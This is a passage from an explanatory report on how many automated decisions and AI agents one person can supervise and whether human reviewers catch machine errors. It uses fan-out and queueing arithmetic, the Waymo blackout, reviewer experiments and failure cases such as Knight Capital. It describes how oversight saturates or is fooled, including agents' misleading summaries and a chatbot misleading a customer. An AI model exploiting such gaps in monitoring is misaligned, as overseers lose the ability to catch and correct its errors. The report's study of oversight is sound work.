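A count of AI agents is only slightly more relevant to this question. At C.H. Robinson, one agent prices five kinds of trucking shipment, while a single task in ocean or air freight can take more than a dozen agents working together. Ocean freight looks far more automated by number of agents, but the company's AI had only begun to manage ocean bookings in October 2026.

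### What firms would have to publish

A firm could settle the question for a given type of decision, such as personal loans, by publishing figures for two or more years using the same definitions. The figures would need to show how many decisions its software made alone, how many of those a person checked before they took effect, and how many a person checked afterwards. They would also need to include both the number of people who did this work and the hours they spent on it.

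The firm would need to count control staff separately from employees who process cases in the same department. It could also report how many reviewers joined, how many left and how many had once made the kind of decisions they review, to show whether the supply of reviewers is shrinking.

Much of this information should already exist in payroll records and system logs, though many firms may not record the hours spent on review. A bank could reasonably object that publishing how rarely it checks £500 loans would help fraudsters. In that case, it could give the detailed figures to its regulator and publish only whether coverage had risen or fallen.

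## How many automated decisions can one person supervise?

One person can supervise dozens of machines or barely two, depending on how often each machine needs help, how long the help takes, what happens while a machine waits, and whether many machines are likely to get stuck at the same time. Companies that publish supervision ratios rarely publish these details, but simple arithmetic shows what they would have to be for a ratio to work.

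### Seconds per decision

Suppose a lender has five reviewers who each work six hours a day, and its software makes 10,000 decisions a day. The reviewers have 108,000 seconds between them, or 10.8 seconds per decision, which might be enough to read a two-line summary. If the number of decisions then grows tenfold and the lender halves its review staff to two full-time reviewers and one half-time, they have 0.54 seconds per decision, which is perhaps enough to read the applicant's name.

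In practice, reviewers would read fewer cases for longer. At three minutes a case, the original five could read 600 a day, or 6 per cent of the decisions. The smaller team could read 300 out of 100,000, or 0.3 per cent. A claim about review coverage therefore means little without the time per case. If the lender said that the smaller team looked at every decision, the team would have only about half a second for each.

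The lender could instead give reviewers only the cases the software escalates. If it escalates 2 per cent of 10,000 decisions, reviewers have nine minutes for each of the 200 cases. At the larger scale, 2 per cent is 2,000 cases, and reviewers have 27 seconds for each. To restore the nine minutes, the software would have to escalate only 0.1 per cent. Better software might reduce escalations that far, but a looser confidence threshold would too, and the reviewers' workload would look the same either way.

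### The fan-out formula

Time per case is a natural measure for a stream of short decisions. For machines that work on longer tasks and occasionally need help, robotics researchers use *fan-out*, the number of machines one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as one of several measures of how much attention a robot demands. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula:

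fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a machine before its performance drops below some minimum. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it. If an AI agent runs for 57 minutes unaided and then needs three minutes of help, its fan-out, the number of such agents one person can supervise, is 60/3 = 20. In each hour, the person gives three minutes to each of 20 agents and has no time left over.

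The fan-out depends heavily on interaction time. If the person also needs three minutes to read the agent's log and work out what it was doing, the fan-out drops to 63/6, or 10.5. A clearer screen could therefore raise the fan-out as much as a more capable agent could. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats interface design and robot autonomy together when estimating how much time an operator has for other robots.

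Neglect time is harder to measure, because somebody has to check an agent's work to find out how long it runs before its error rate becomes unacceptable. The system already logs the time between an agent's requests for help, but using that instead could mislead the shop. An agent that wrongly rejects every claim for a cracked lamp may never ask for help, and by this measure one person could supervise any number of such agents.

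### Waiting for help

A fan-out of 20 also assumes that the agents need help in perfect rotation. Real requests bunch together, so some agents have to wait. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, one person handles them, and the time per case varies randomly around an average. If the person is busy for a share *u* of the time, then

average wait = *u*/(1 − *u*) × average time per case

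If cases take three minutes on average, the average wait is 3 minutes when the person is busy half the time, 12 minutes at 80 per cent and 57 minutes at 95 per cent. The wait rises so steeply because a person who is busy 95 per cent of the time has only the other 5 per cent to clear a backlog. If every case took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply.

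This formula only approximates waits for a fixed set of agents, because it assumes that new requests keep arriving however long the queue gets. An agent that is already waiting can't send another request, so a version of the model for a fixed set gives shorter waits. The table assumes that agents run for an average of 57 minutes and then need an average of three minutes of help.

| Agents per person | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait | Agents working at any moment |
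|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 2 minutes | 9.2 |
| 15 | 70% | 5 minutes | 13.2 |
| 20 | 87% | 9 minutes | 16.5 |
| 30 | 99.5% | 30 minutes | 18.9 |

Going from 20 agents to 30 adds only 2.4 working agents, because most of the extra ones are waiting in the queue. One person can't keep more than 19 agents working, however many the firm buys.

Requests wait less when two people share a queue than when each has their own. In the simple model, when each person is busy 80 per cent of the time, sharing cuts the average wait from 12 minutes to about five, because one person can take a request while the other is occupied.

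There is some evidence for giving operators slack, although managers may find it hard to leave anyone idle half the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo used an experiment and a simulation to study teams of operators who each managed several robots. The simulation suggested that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

### Experiments with robots

Experiments have also found a levelling-off like the one in the table. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood developed a way to measure how many robots one person can control. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) recounts that in one of their simulated search tasks, where users gave the robots goals, the benefit of extra robots tailed off at about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator commanded 8 to 12 robots at once.

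Other tasks allow far fewer. *Plan or not* (2014) describes an urban search and rescue experiment in which participants worked with a remote robot and also answered puzzle questions. The fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. Since fan-out is one divided by the share of a person's time that each machine takes up, the planning robot needed about 43 per cent of the participant's time and the other about 60 per cent. Planning helped, but three of these robots would still have been too many for one person.

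Some tasks may have no such ceiling. Olsen and Wood thought the levelling-off point depended heavily on the task, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* found tasks without one, using large swarms of simple robots. If an operator can send one command to a whole group, the interaction time per robot becomes tiny. Similarly, a manager could change the refund limit for all agents at once, which would take no longer with 1,000 agents than with 20. But a mistake in such a command also affects the whole group.

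This evidence is suggestive at best for banks and call centres, because the participants were controlling robots, often simulated ones, and some studies were very small. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* mentions earlier studies of swarm control with 5, 18 and 32 participants. A bank would do better to run its own test, adding agents one at a time until the work stops improving.

### When every machine asks at once

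The queue calculations above assume that agents get stuck independently. If the shop's order database fails, all 20 agents may ask for help in the same minute. The first gets help immediately, the second waits three minutes, and the last waits 57 minutes while the person deals with the other 19. The average wait is 28.5 minutes, about three times as long as on a normal day. If the person can send all 20 the same instruction, such as to pause until the database is back, they can clear the whole queue in three minutes.

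Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some of the delays added to the congestion.

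The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled during the city's December power outage and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which may include repeat stops by the same car. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), but that doesn't show how long the cars waited for an answer.

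Waymo's staffing seems to work on an ordinary day. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. A large group that shares requests can easily absorb random peaks, because hundreds of cars are unlikely to need help at the same moment for unrelated reasons. A blackout, however, can make hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason.

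If 70 assistants had been on duty that evening and each request took two minutes, answering 1,500 simultaneous requests would have taken about 43 minutes. The real requests were more spread out, but a car that got past one dark junction could soon reach another and send another request. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started to have trouble.

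The order in which assistants handled requests also mattered. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. An assistant who took requests in order of arrival could tell a car to proceed while another was still blocking it.

According to SFCTA, Waymo has since created a triage system. Waymo also says it is giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they need less confirmation. The second change probably matters more. In the example above, doubling the staff to 140 would reduce the 43 minutes to 21, while preventing 90% of the requests would reduce them to about four minutes.

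### What the published ratios mean

McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* estimates that one person can typically "supervise" (McKinsey's quotation marks) 20 or more AI agents in identity checks and anti-money-laundering work. McKinsey bases the estimate on its own experience, without published data, and advises banks on this kind of project.

McKinsey also says that people should handle only the most complex exceptions and escalations, typically less than 15 to 20 per cent of the total. Suppose one person supervises 20 agents, each agent handles 40 cases a day, and 15 per cent of those cases go to the person. The person then has 120 difficult cases a day and, in six hours of work, three minutes for each. If a difficult case takes half an hour, the person can handle only 12 a day, which limits each agent to four cases. One person could still supervise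 20 agents if the agents are slow or if far fewer cases need a person.

McKinsey's agents can also work in squads, in which one might retrieve documents, another analyse them and a third check the output. If five agents work on each case, 20 agents make up only four squads. The claimed rise in productivity ranges from 200 to 2,000 per cent, and such a wide range does little to support a particular ratio of agents to people.

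Waymo's figure of 43 vehicles per assistant counts the whole fleet, including cars that are charging or parked, so the number of moving cars per assistant is lower. It also counts only the 70 assistants on duty at one time, although KQED describes 70 as the number Waymo employs. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 employees working 40 hours a week, which would mean only ten vehicles per employee. Most importantly, the assistants answer requests and do not continuously monitor the cars. A person who had to watch 43 live videos would miss most of what happened.

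These figures at least put an upper limit on how much help the cars get. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour, and 70 assistants have a combined 4,200 minutes of working time each hour. They can't spend more than about 1.8 minutes per ride on average, and they probably spend much less.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes an investigation in which all seven driverless-vehicle companies questioned, including Waymo, Tesla and Aurora, refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate the fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise. May Mobility, another of the seven, replied that the companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead people. That worry is reasonable, but a common definition of an intervention would address it better than secrecy.

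| Work | Machines per person | Basis of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks in banks | 20 or more | McKinsey's estimate |
| Robotaxis | About 43 | Waymo's whole fleet, divided by assistants on duty |
| Simulated search robots | About 8 | Point at which extra robots added little |
| Search-and-rescue robots | 1.66 to 2.30 | Fan-out in an experiment |

Good public figures on how many money-laundering alerts each analyst handles are hard to find. If each alert takes 20 minutes, as assumed earlier, an analyst with six working hours can read 18 a day. To cover 180, she would have only two minutes for each.

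### Why agents may be harder to supervise than robots

Several papers from 2026 warn that AI agents could overload the people who supervise them. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that opaque agents that adapt and delegate tasks make it harder for an operator to understand what is happening and leave less time to intervene. In the formula, this raises interaction time and lowers neglect time, both of which reduce fan-out. They conclude that having an operator present is not enough to show that there is human oversight. They consider military systems and leave the assessment of supervision to later research, but a freight agent that hands parts of a booking to other agents poses the same difficulty.

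*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of systems with several agents. Suppose one agent's mistake leads three others to ask their human supervisor for help, and each of those delays three more, which also ask for help. The supervisor then has 12 more requests to handle, which take 36 minutes at three minutes each. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) sees a more general change, in which the main problem of oversight becomes allocating people's attention instead of giving commands.

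These are mostly conceptual arguments, not measurements of overloaded staff. Agents could also reduce the load in some ways. A robot stuck behind a box may only be able to send a picture, whereas an agent can summarize the case and suggest an answer. An accurate summary saves the person time, but one that omits a crucial fact may lead her to approve a mistake more quickly.

### Which work permits high ratios?

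Warehouse robots are well suited to a high ratio of robots to supervisors. Most of their decisions concern routes, a wrong one wastes a few seconds, and a stationary robot can usually wait for a technician. Appointment scheduling is similar, as long as the agent refers questions to a person well before the truck sets off. If it does so an hour before the pickup and the average wait for an answer is 30 minutes, many of the answers will arrive too late.

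Another reason one person can supervise many refund decisions is that the payment system's £50 limit caps the cost of each mistake. The shop may therefore be content for an employee to read only unusual cases or a small sample. A wrong refusal is also easy to reverse if the customer complains. A frozen bank account is more urgent, because the customer may be unable to buy food while she waits. A large transfer to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

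One person can supervise only a few complex investigations, even with excellent software. Better software can reduce the number of such cases or prepare the evidence, but if an investigator needs two hours to understand a network of companies, she can decide only three cases in six hours, even if the bank gives her 20 agents.

The highest safe ratio also depends on what a machine does when nobody answers. Interiano (2026) states in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that an Aurora truck that gets no reply will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Aurora therefore needs fewer assistants than it would if every truck depended on an instant reply, though it did not give its ratio when the senator asked. A team can manage one stopped truck, but if a software fault stopped all 200 of the trucks that Aurora expected to have by the end of 2026, and each took an assistant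 five minutes, a team of ten would need an hour and 40 minutes to get them moving again.

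## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of the machine's mistakes, but the share varies greatly with the task. Review removes an error only if the case reaches a reviewer, she notices the error, and she both may and does correct it:

share of errors removed = share that reach a reviewer × share she notices × share she may and does correct

Suppose a lender's software makes 100,000 decisions a month and gets 2,000 of them wrong. Of those errors, 60 per cent reach a reviewer, who notices half of the ones she sees and corrects 90 per cent of the ones she notices. Although none of these rates looks terrible, review corrects only 27 per cent of the errors (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9), or 540, and leaves 1,460 in place.

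| Change | Errors removed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 1,460 |
| 90% reach a reviewer, not 60% | 810 | 1,190 |
| She notices 80%, not 50% | 864 | 1,136 |
| She corrects everything she notices | 600 | 1,400 |

Changing one factor can affect another. If the lender sends more cases to the same reviewers, they have less time for each. If the share of mistakes that reaches them rose to 90 per cent but the share of those they notice fell to a third, review would still remove only 27 per cent of all mistakes.

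Reviewers also create errors by changing correct decisions. Suppose they review 10,000 decisions a month, of which 1,200 are wrong. If they wrongly change 3 per cent of the 8,800 correct ones, they add 264 errors, offsetting almost half of the errors they fix. At about 6 per cent, the lender would have as many errors as with no review.

### Which errors reach a reviewer?

A firm that reviews a random 9 per cent of its decisions will see about 9 per cent of the errors. It can see more of them by choosing cases on which the software is unsure, provided the software tends to be unsure when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received 122 test items on which an AI had low confidence. The AI had got 76 of them (62 per cent) wrong.

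But such a filter lets through the errors the software makes with confidence, like the one that lost the plumber his van loan. The lender can estimate how many there are by checking some of the cases it didn't send to reviewers. In the example above, those 90,000 cases contain 800 errors, so a careful check of 1,000 of them should find about nine.

### Bainbridge's operator

The classic argument that people make poor monitors comes from industrial plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators. The operators have to watch the system and take over when it fails, and both jobs need skills that they no longer practise.

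An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the expert may perform like the novice. She also knows less about the plant's current state. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but nobody can do that before an emergency. Something has usually gone wrong when she takes over, so she needs more skill than usual even though her skill has declined.

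Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth, who had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. She concludes that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is probably too strong, since Mackworth's participants got worse at the task but still noticed some of the double steps. Asking the operator to write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

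The reviewer also needs something to compare the machine's decision with. If a bank installed a credit model because it predicts default better than underwriters do, an underwriter who disagrees with it will often be wrong. She can't redo the calculation either, so she can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". It is easier if the underwriter knows something the model doesn't, such as that the applicant's employer has just closed.

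A good control system can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a depot's stock records are correct but thieves take five cases of water a day. The reordering software orders five more each day, the shelves stay full, and a planner who watches for shortages sees nothing unusual.

Bainbridge's evidence comes mostly from process control and aviation, where an operator may have seconds to act. A loan reviewer can usually take a few minutes and must decide each case, which should keep her more alert than someone waiting for an alarm. Bainbridge's argument applies better to a human on the loop, who may have nothing to do for days. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of case studies, concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but the ironies remain. The review relies on published or reported cases, so it can't show how common the ironies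 are.

To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested that they run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if managers rejected that idea. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice on the job.

### Bankers who ignored good advice

The large experiment closest to bank lending, which tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany, found a different problem (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre).

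The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants, with each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and picked one from each pair. Bankers picked borrowers and recruiters picked people to do sums, and both earned more if their choices performed well.

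About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that didn't. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had.

| Group | Average result of the applicants they chose | Average result if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers, no AI | 109.1 repaid | – |
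| Bankers, generic AI | 109.8 repaid | 119.8 repaid |
| Bankers, fair AI | 107.2 repaid | 114.9 repaid |
| Recruiters, no AI | 59.1 sums | – |
| Recruiters, generic AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |
| Recruiters, fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |

Without AI, the professionals chose no better than chance, and AI did not improve their choices because they mostly ignored it. Even when the AI's output strongly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and say they did not observe automation bias.

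Although the reviewers gave up most of the benefit of the AI's predictions, they still adopted some of its bias. The generic AI gave Germans better grades than Italians, and the professionals who used it became less likely to choose Italians. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

The result for gender is less clear. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while the generic AI favoured men. The conference paper reports that this AI turned the professionals' bias against men into a bias against women, but one section of the longer report says only that it reduced the bias against men.

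There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a bank. Guessing from a stranger's age and income how many sums she can do is an odd task, whereas a real underwriter has a payslip to read and can phone the applicant. The bankers also earned only €4.40 on average. The AI's advantage may be inflated too, since the researchers didn't test their models on a separate set of applicants.

Still, how much the professionals said they relied on the AI had no significant relation to how often they followed it. That should worry any bank that asks its reviewers how carefully they work.

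### When do people follow bad advice?

Other experiments have found the problem that Gaudeul and colleagues expected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that dermatologists became less accurate when researchers showed them an AI's wrong answer. In another experiment it describes, participants anchored on the risk score they saw. Seeing the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased the racial disparity in those decisions.

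Researchers often measure this as *overreliance*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. *Underreliance* is the share of its right answers that a person rejects. *From Text to Trust* (2025) uses both measures, and the bankers above would score badly on underreliance. But overreliance includes mistakes that people would have made without the AI. Suppose an AI gets 100 cases wrong and reviewers agree with it on 40. If reviewers working alone would have got 30 of the same cases wrong, the AI's advice caused only about ten of the mistakes.

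*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compares people who had an AI's help with people who didn't. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who didn't respond to a claim, and a reviewer has to check that the case meets each legal requirement. People working alone were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. People working with the AI caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice. On most requirements, they were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone.

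This is the most encouraging result for human review, and it comes from work that resembles a bank's back office more than an investment game does. It is also evidence against the idea that people are bad at oversight in general. Perhaps the main difference is whether the reviewer can check the answer. A reviewer can search court papers for a missing document, but reviewers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no way to confirm that an applicant would repay.

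The share of errors that reviewers notice probably differs within a single firm, depending on whether they can check the decision against evidence. An underwriter can compare a payslip with a bank statement and find that the software misread the income, but she can't look up whether the borrower will lose their job next year. A shop employee can see the crack in a photo of a lamp, but would struggle to tell whether a customer who reports a missing parcel is lying. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, says its analysis of credit lending shows that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. That may be true when the reviewer can find out more, but when she can't, she won't necessarily guess better than the software.

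The test with 122 low-confidence items gave people the cases where their help mattered most. One form of AI assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the AI got right. On items it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* interprets the difference as a sign of overreliance, and reports that people who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

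Averaged over all 122 items, though, accuracy rose by about ten points. The same result looks good to a firm that wants better decisions overall but bad to one that hired the reviewers to catch the AI's errors.

### Can a better screen help?

Designers have tried to make reviewers more critical by changing what reviewers see. One approach, explaining the AI's recommendation, has had mixed results. *From Text to Trust* tested analysis written by a language model in two tasks, predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. The analysis made no significant difference to accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also saw how each characteristic affected the AI's grade, but this didn't help them much.

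Telling people when the AI is unsure looks more promising. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which overreliance fell when AI answers expressed uncertainty in words. It also cites a warning from Schuff and colleagues that superficial features can lead people to misread explanations. For example, a reviewer might find an explanation persuasive because it is fluent.

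Another method is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) lists it among the measures meant to reduce overreliance. For example, a bank could hide the software's recommendation until the underwriter has entered her own. She would then have to assess every case herself, which a bank that automated lending to save her time may not want. The bank could use the method only on large loans.

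Paying people for good results may not be enough to ensure good decisions. The bankers and recruiters had a financial reason to choose well but did no better than chance, although the researchers didn't compare them with a group on fixed pay.

### Noticing an error and leaving it alone

Experiments usually record only the reviewer's final choice, so their results don't show whether the reviewer missed an error or saw it and let it pass. In a workplace, better training might help reviewers who miss errors but not those who notice them and let them pass.

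Some reviewers cannot correct individual cases. On agent platforms where people can intervene only by stopping every agent, an employee who spots one wrong refund may reasonably leave it. Other reviewers can correct a case but have a reason not to. A loan officer who approves a loan the software recommended can blame the software if the borrower defaults, but if she overrules a refusal and the borrower defaults, she is responsible for the decision.

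Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants and found that these professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers both this guidance and data on their own performance.

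Time pressure can affect whether reviewers notice mistakes and whether they correct them. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that the people who review Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Confirming a ban is quicker than reopening it, because reopening it requires an investigation.

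### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) examines 41 such policies. One of the two flaws he found is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad recommendations and override good ones, and Green doubts that training or explanations solve this.

If oversight doesn't work, a policy that requires it gives false reassurance and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee who signed off on the decision. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they introduce the algorithm.

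His first claim now looks too broad, since the people who reviewed default judgments did catch most of the AI's mistakes. He was also writing about governments, and a bank that loses money on bad loans has a stronger incentive than a benefits office to find out whether its reviewers are any good. But the bank has less incentive to find people it wrongly refused, because they cost it only profit it never sees. The demand for evidence in advance is still reasonable despite both objections, because a firm whose reviewers catch most errors should be able to show it.

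### Overseeing AI agents

Research on how people oversee AI agents mostly concerns software developers, who adopted agents early. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the task with it, watched it run and reviewed the result afterwards.

They also took shortcuts. Some treated code as correct if it passed its tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results. This is sensible if the tests are good, but code can pass them and still be wrong. A freight broker could make the same mistake by assuming a booking is right because the carrier's system accepted it, even though the system would also accept a booking to Portland, Maine, that should have gone to Portland, Oregon.

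Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. A sample this small can't show how common the shortcuts are. The researchers expect less experienced users to have more trouble. That is plausible, but a freight planner's job may be easier in one respect, since she can read a price quote much faster than a developer can read a thousand lines of code.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention. A user who gets 60 harmless requests a day learns to click "yes", and the 61st may be to delete a customer's records. Warnings can fail in much the same way, as the Citigroup case in the next section shows.

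Mitchell and colleagues also worry about developers training later systems on people's feedback. If a reviewer approves wrong refusals without reading them, a lender that uses her approvals as training data will train its next model to treat those refusals as correct. Their remedies include rotating overseers, adding deliberate pauses and giving people practice at the underlying work.

Their position paper reviews other research and reports no new data. Some of its evidence on developers comes from the 17 interviews, and Passi is an author of both papers, so the two are not independent evidence. Neither paper measured how many of an agent's errors people catch.

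### What does a low override rate mean?

Firms can easily count how often their reviewers change a decision, but this number can mean almost anything. Leaving aside mistaken changes,

override rate = error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

Two lenders can report the same override rate even if one leaves far more errors uncorrected. Suppose both have a rate of 0.9 per cent. The first lender's software is wrong in 1 per cent of the cases that reviewers see, and they catch 90 per cent of those errors. The second lender's software is wrong in 9 per cent, and its reviewers catch 10 per cent of the errors. After review, 0.1 per cent of the first lender's cases are still wrong, compared with 8.1 per cent of the second's.

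A fall in the rate, like the one Lloyds reported for its fraud specialists, is ambiguous for the same reason. It could reflect better software, less careful checking, or both, since people have good reason to check less when a system improves.

A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either. The bankers in the experiment lost money by rejecting nearly half of the AI's strongest recommendations. Habit can also affect the rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Stevenson which found that judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back. If a manager set a target for overrides, the rate would be even less reliable as evidence of good oversight, because reviewers could meet the target by changing decisions at random.

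### Planting mistakes on purpose

The two lenders could tell their situations apart by planting cases with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

Each lender plants 100 wrong decisions over a month. The first lender's reviewers catch 90 and the second's catch ten. Dividing each lender's override rate, 0.9 per cent, by the share of planted errors its reviewers caught gives an estimate of how often its software is wrong. The estimate is 1 per cent for the first lender (0.9/0.9) and 9 per cent for the second (0.9/0.1). The second lender now knows that both its software and its review are poor.

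If reviewers catch ten of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent, which puts the software's error rate in the same range. That range is still narrow enough to distinguish the software's error rate from the first lender's. With only 20 planted errors, the estimate would be much less precise.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who spots an applicant aged 214 may still miss one whose file contains somebody else's debts. The lender could copy errors from customer complaints, but it should also include some found in its checks of unreviewed cases, because customers don't complain about every kind of mistake. It should report the catch rate for each kind of error separately.

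Reviewers may also become more alert than usual if planted errors turn up once in 50 cases and real ones only once in 1,000. This helps applicants but makes the catch rate look better than it would be without the test. Bainbridge notes that people often suggest artificially increasing the number of events to keep operators attentive. She warns against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it. A lender can reduce the risk of losing reviewers' trust by telling them that it plants cases and revealing each one as soon as they have decided it. Revealing the cases would also give reviewers some of the feedback that the professionals in the European experiment wanted.

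The lender must keep the planted cases away from real customers, so that no one is refused because of a test. It also needs a second person to check a sample of the overrides, because planted errors don't measure how often reviewers change correct decisions. At three minutes each, 100 planted cases a month take five hours of reviewers' time.

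## What has gone wrong, and where were the people?

Regulators and a tribunal have investigated several failures of automated systems in enough detail to show who should have been watching and what they could have noticed. Software at Knight Capital, an American broker, traded too fast for the staff to stop it. At Citigroup, people ignored hundreds of warnings. Metro Bank assumed nothing was wrong because there were no alerts. At Air Canada, an employee admitted that a chatbot had misled a customer, but the airline still refused to refund him.

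| Case | Who should have noticed | What signal they had | Time until correction | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Senior staff and technicians | 97 emails, then a growing position on a screen | About 45 minutes | Over $460 million, plus a $12 million fine |
| Citigroup, 2022 | The trader and two monitoring teams | 711 warnings, then 284 alerts | 14 minutes | $48 million, plus £61.6 million in fines |
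| Metro Bank, 2016–2020 | Financial crime staff and their managers | Rejected records and colleagues' concerns | Almost three years to find the main fault, three months to fix it | £16.7 million fine, plus years of rechecking |
| Air Canada, 2022–2024 | Customer service staff | The customer's screenshot | 15 months | C$812 |

### Too fast to stop

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, much as the pension fund's algorithm did with the supermarket shares.

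The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which also sent out small orders. It was designed to stop when a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, and in 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would trade without limit if anything switched it back on.

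In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check, so nobody noticed the mistake.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened on 1 August. Knight accepted this order from the SEC, the American markets regulator, without admitting or denying its findings. When customers' orders arrived with the flag set, the eighth server ran Power Peg. The router turned 212 orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

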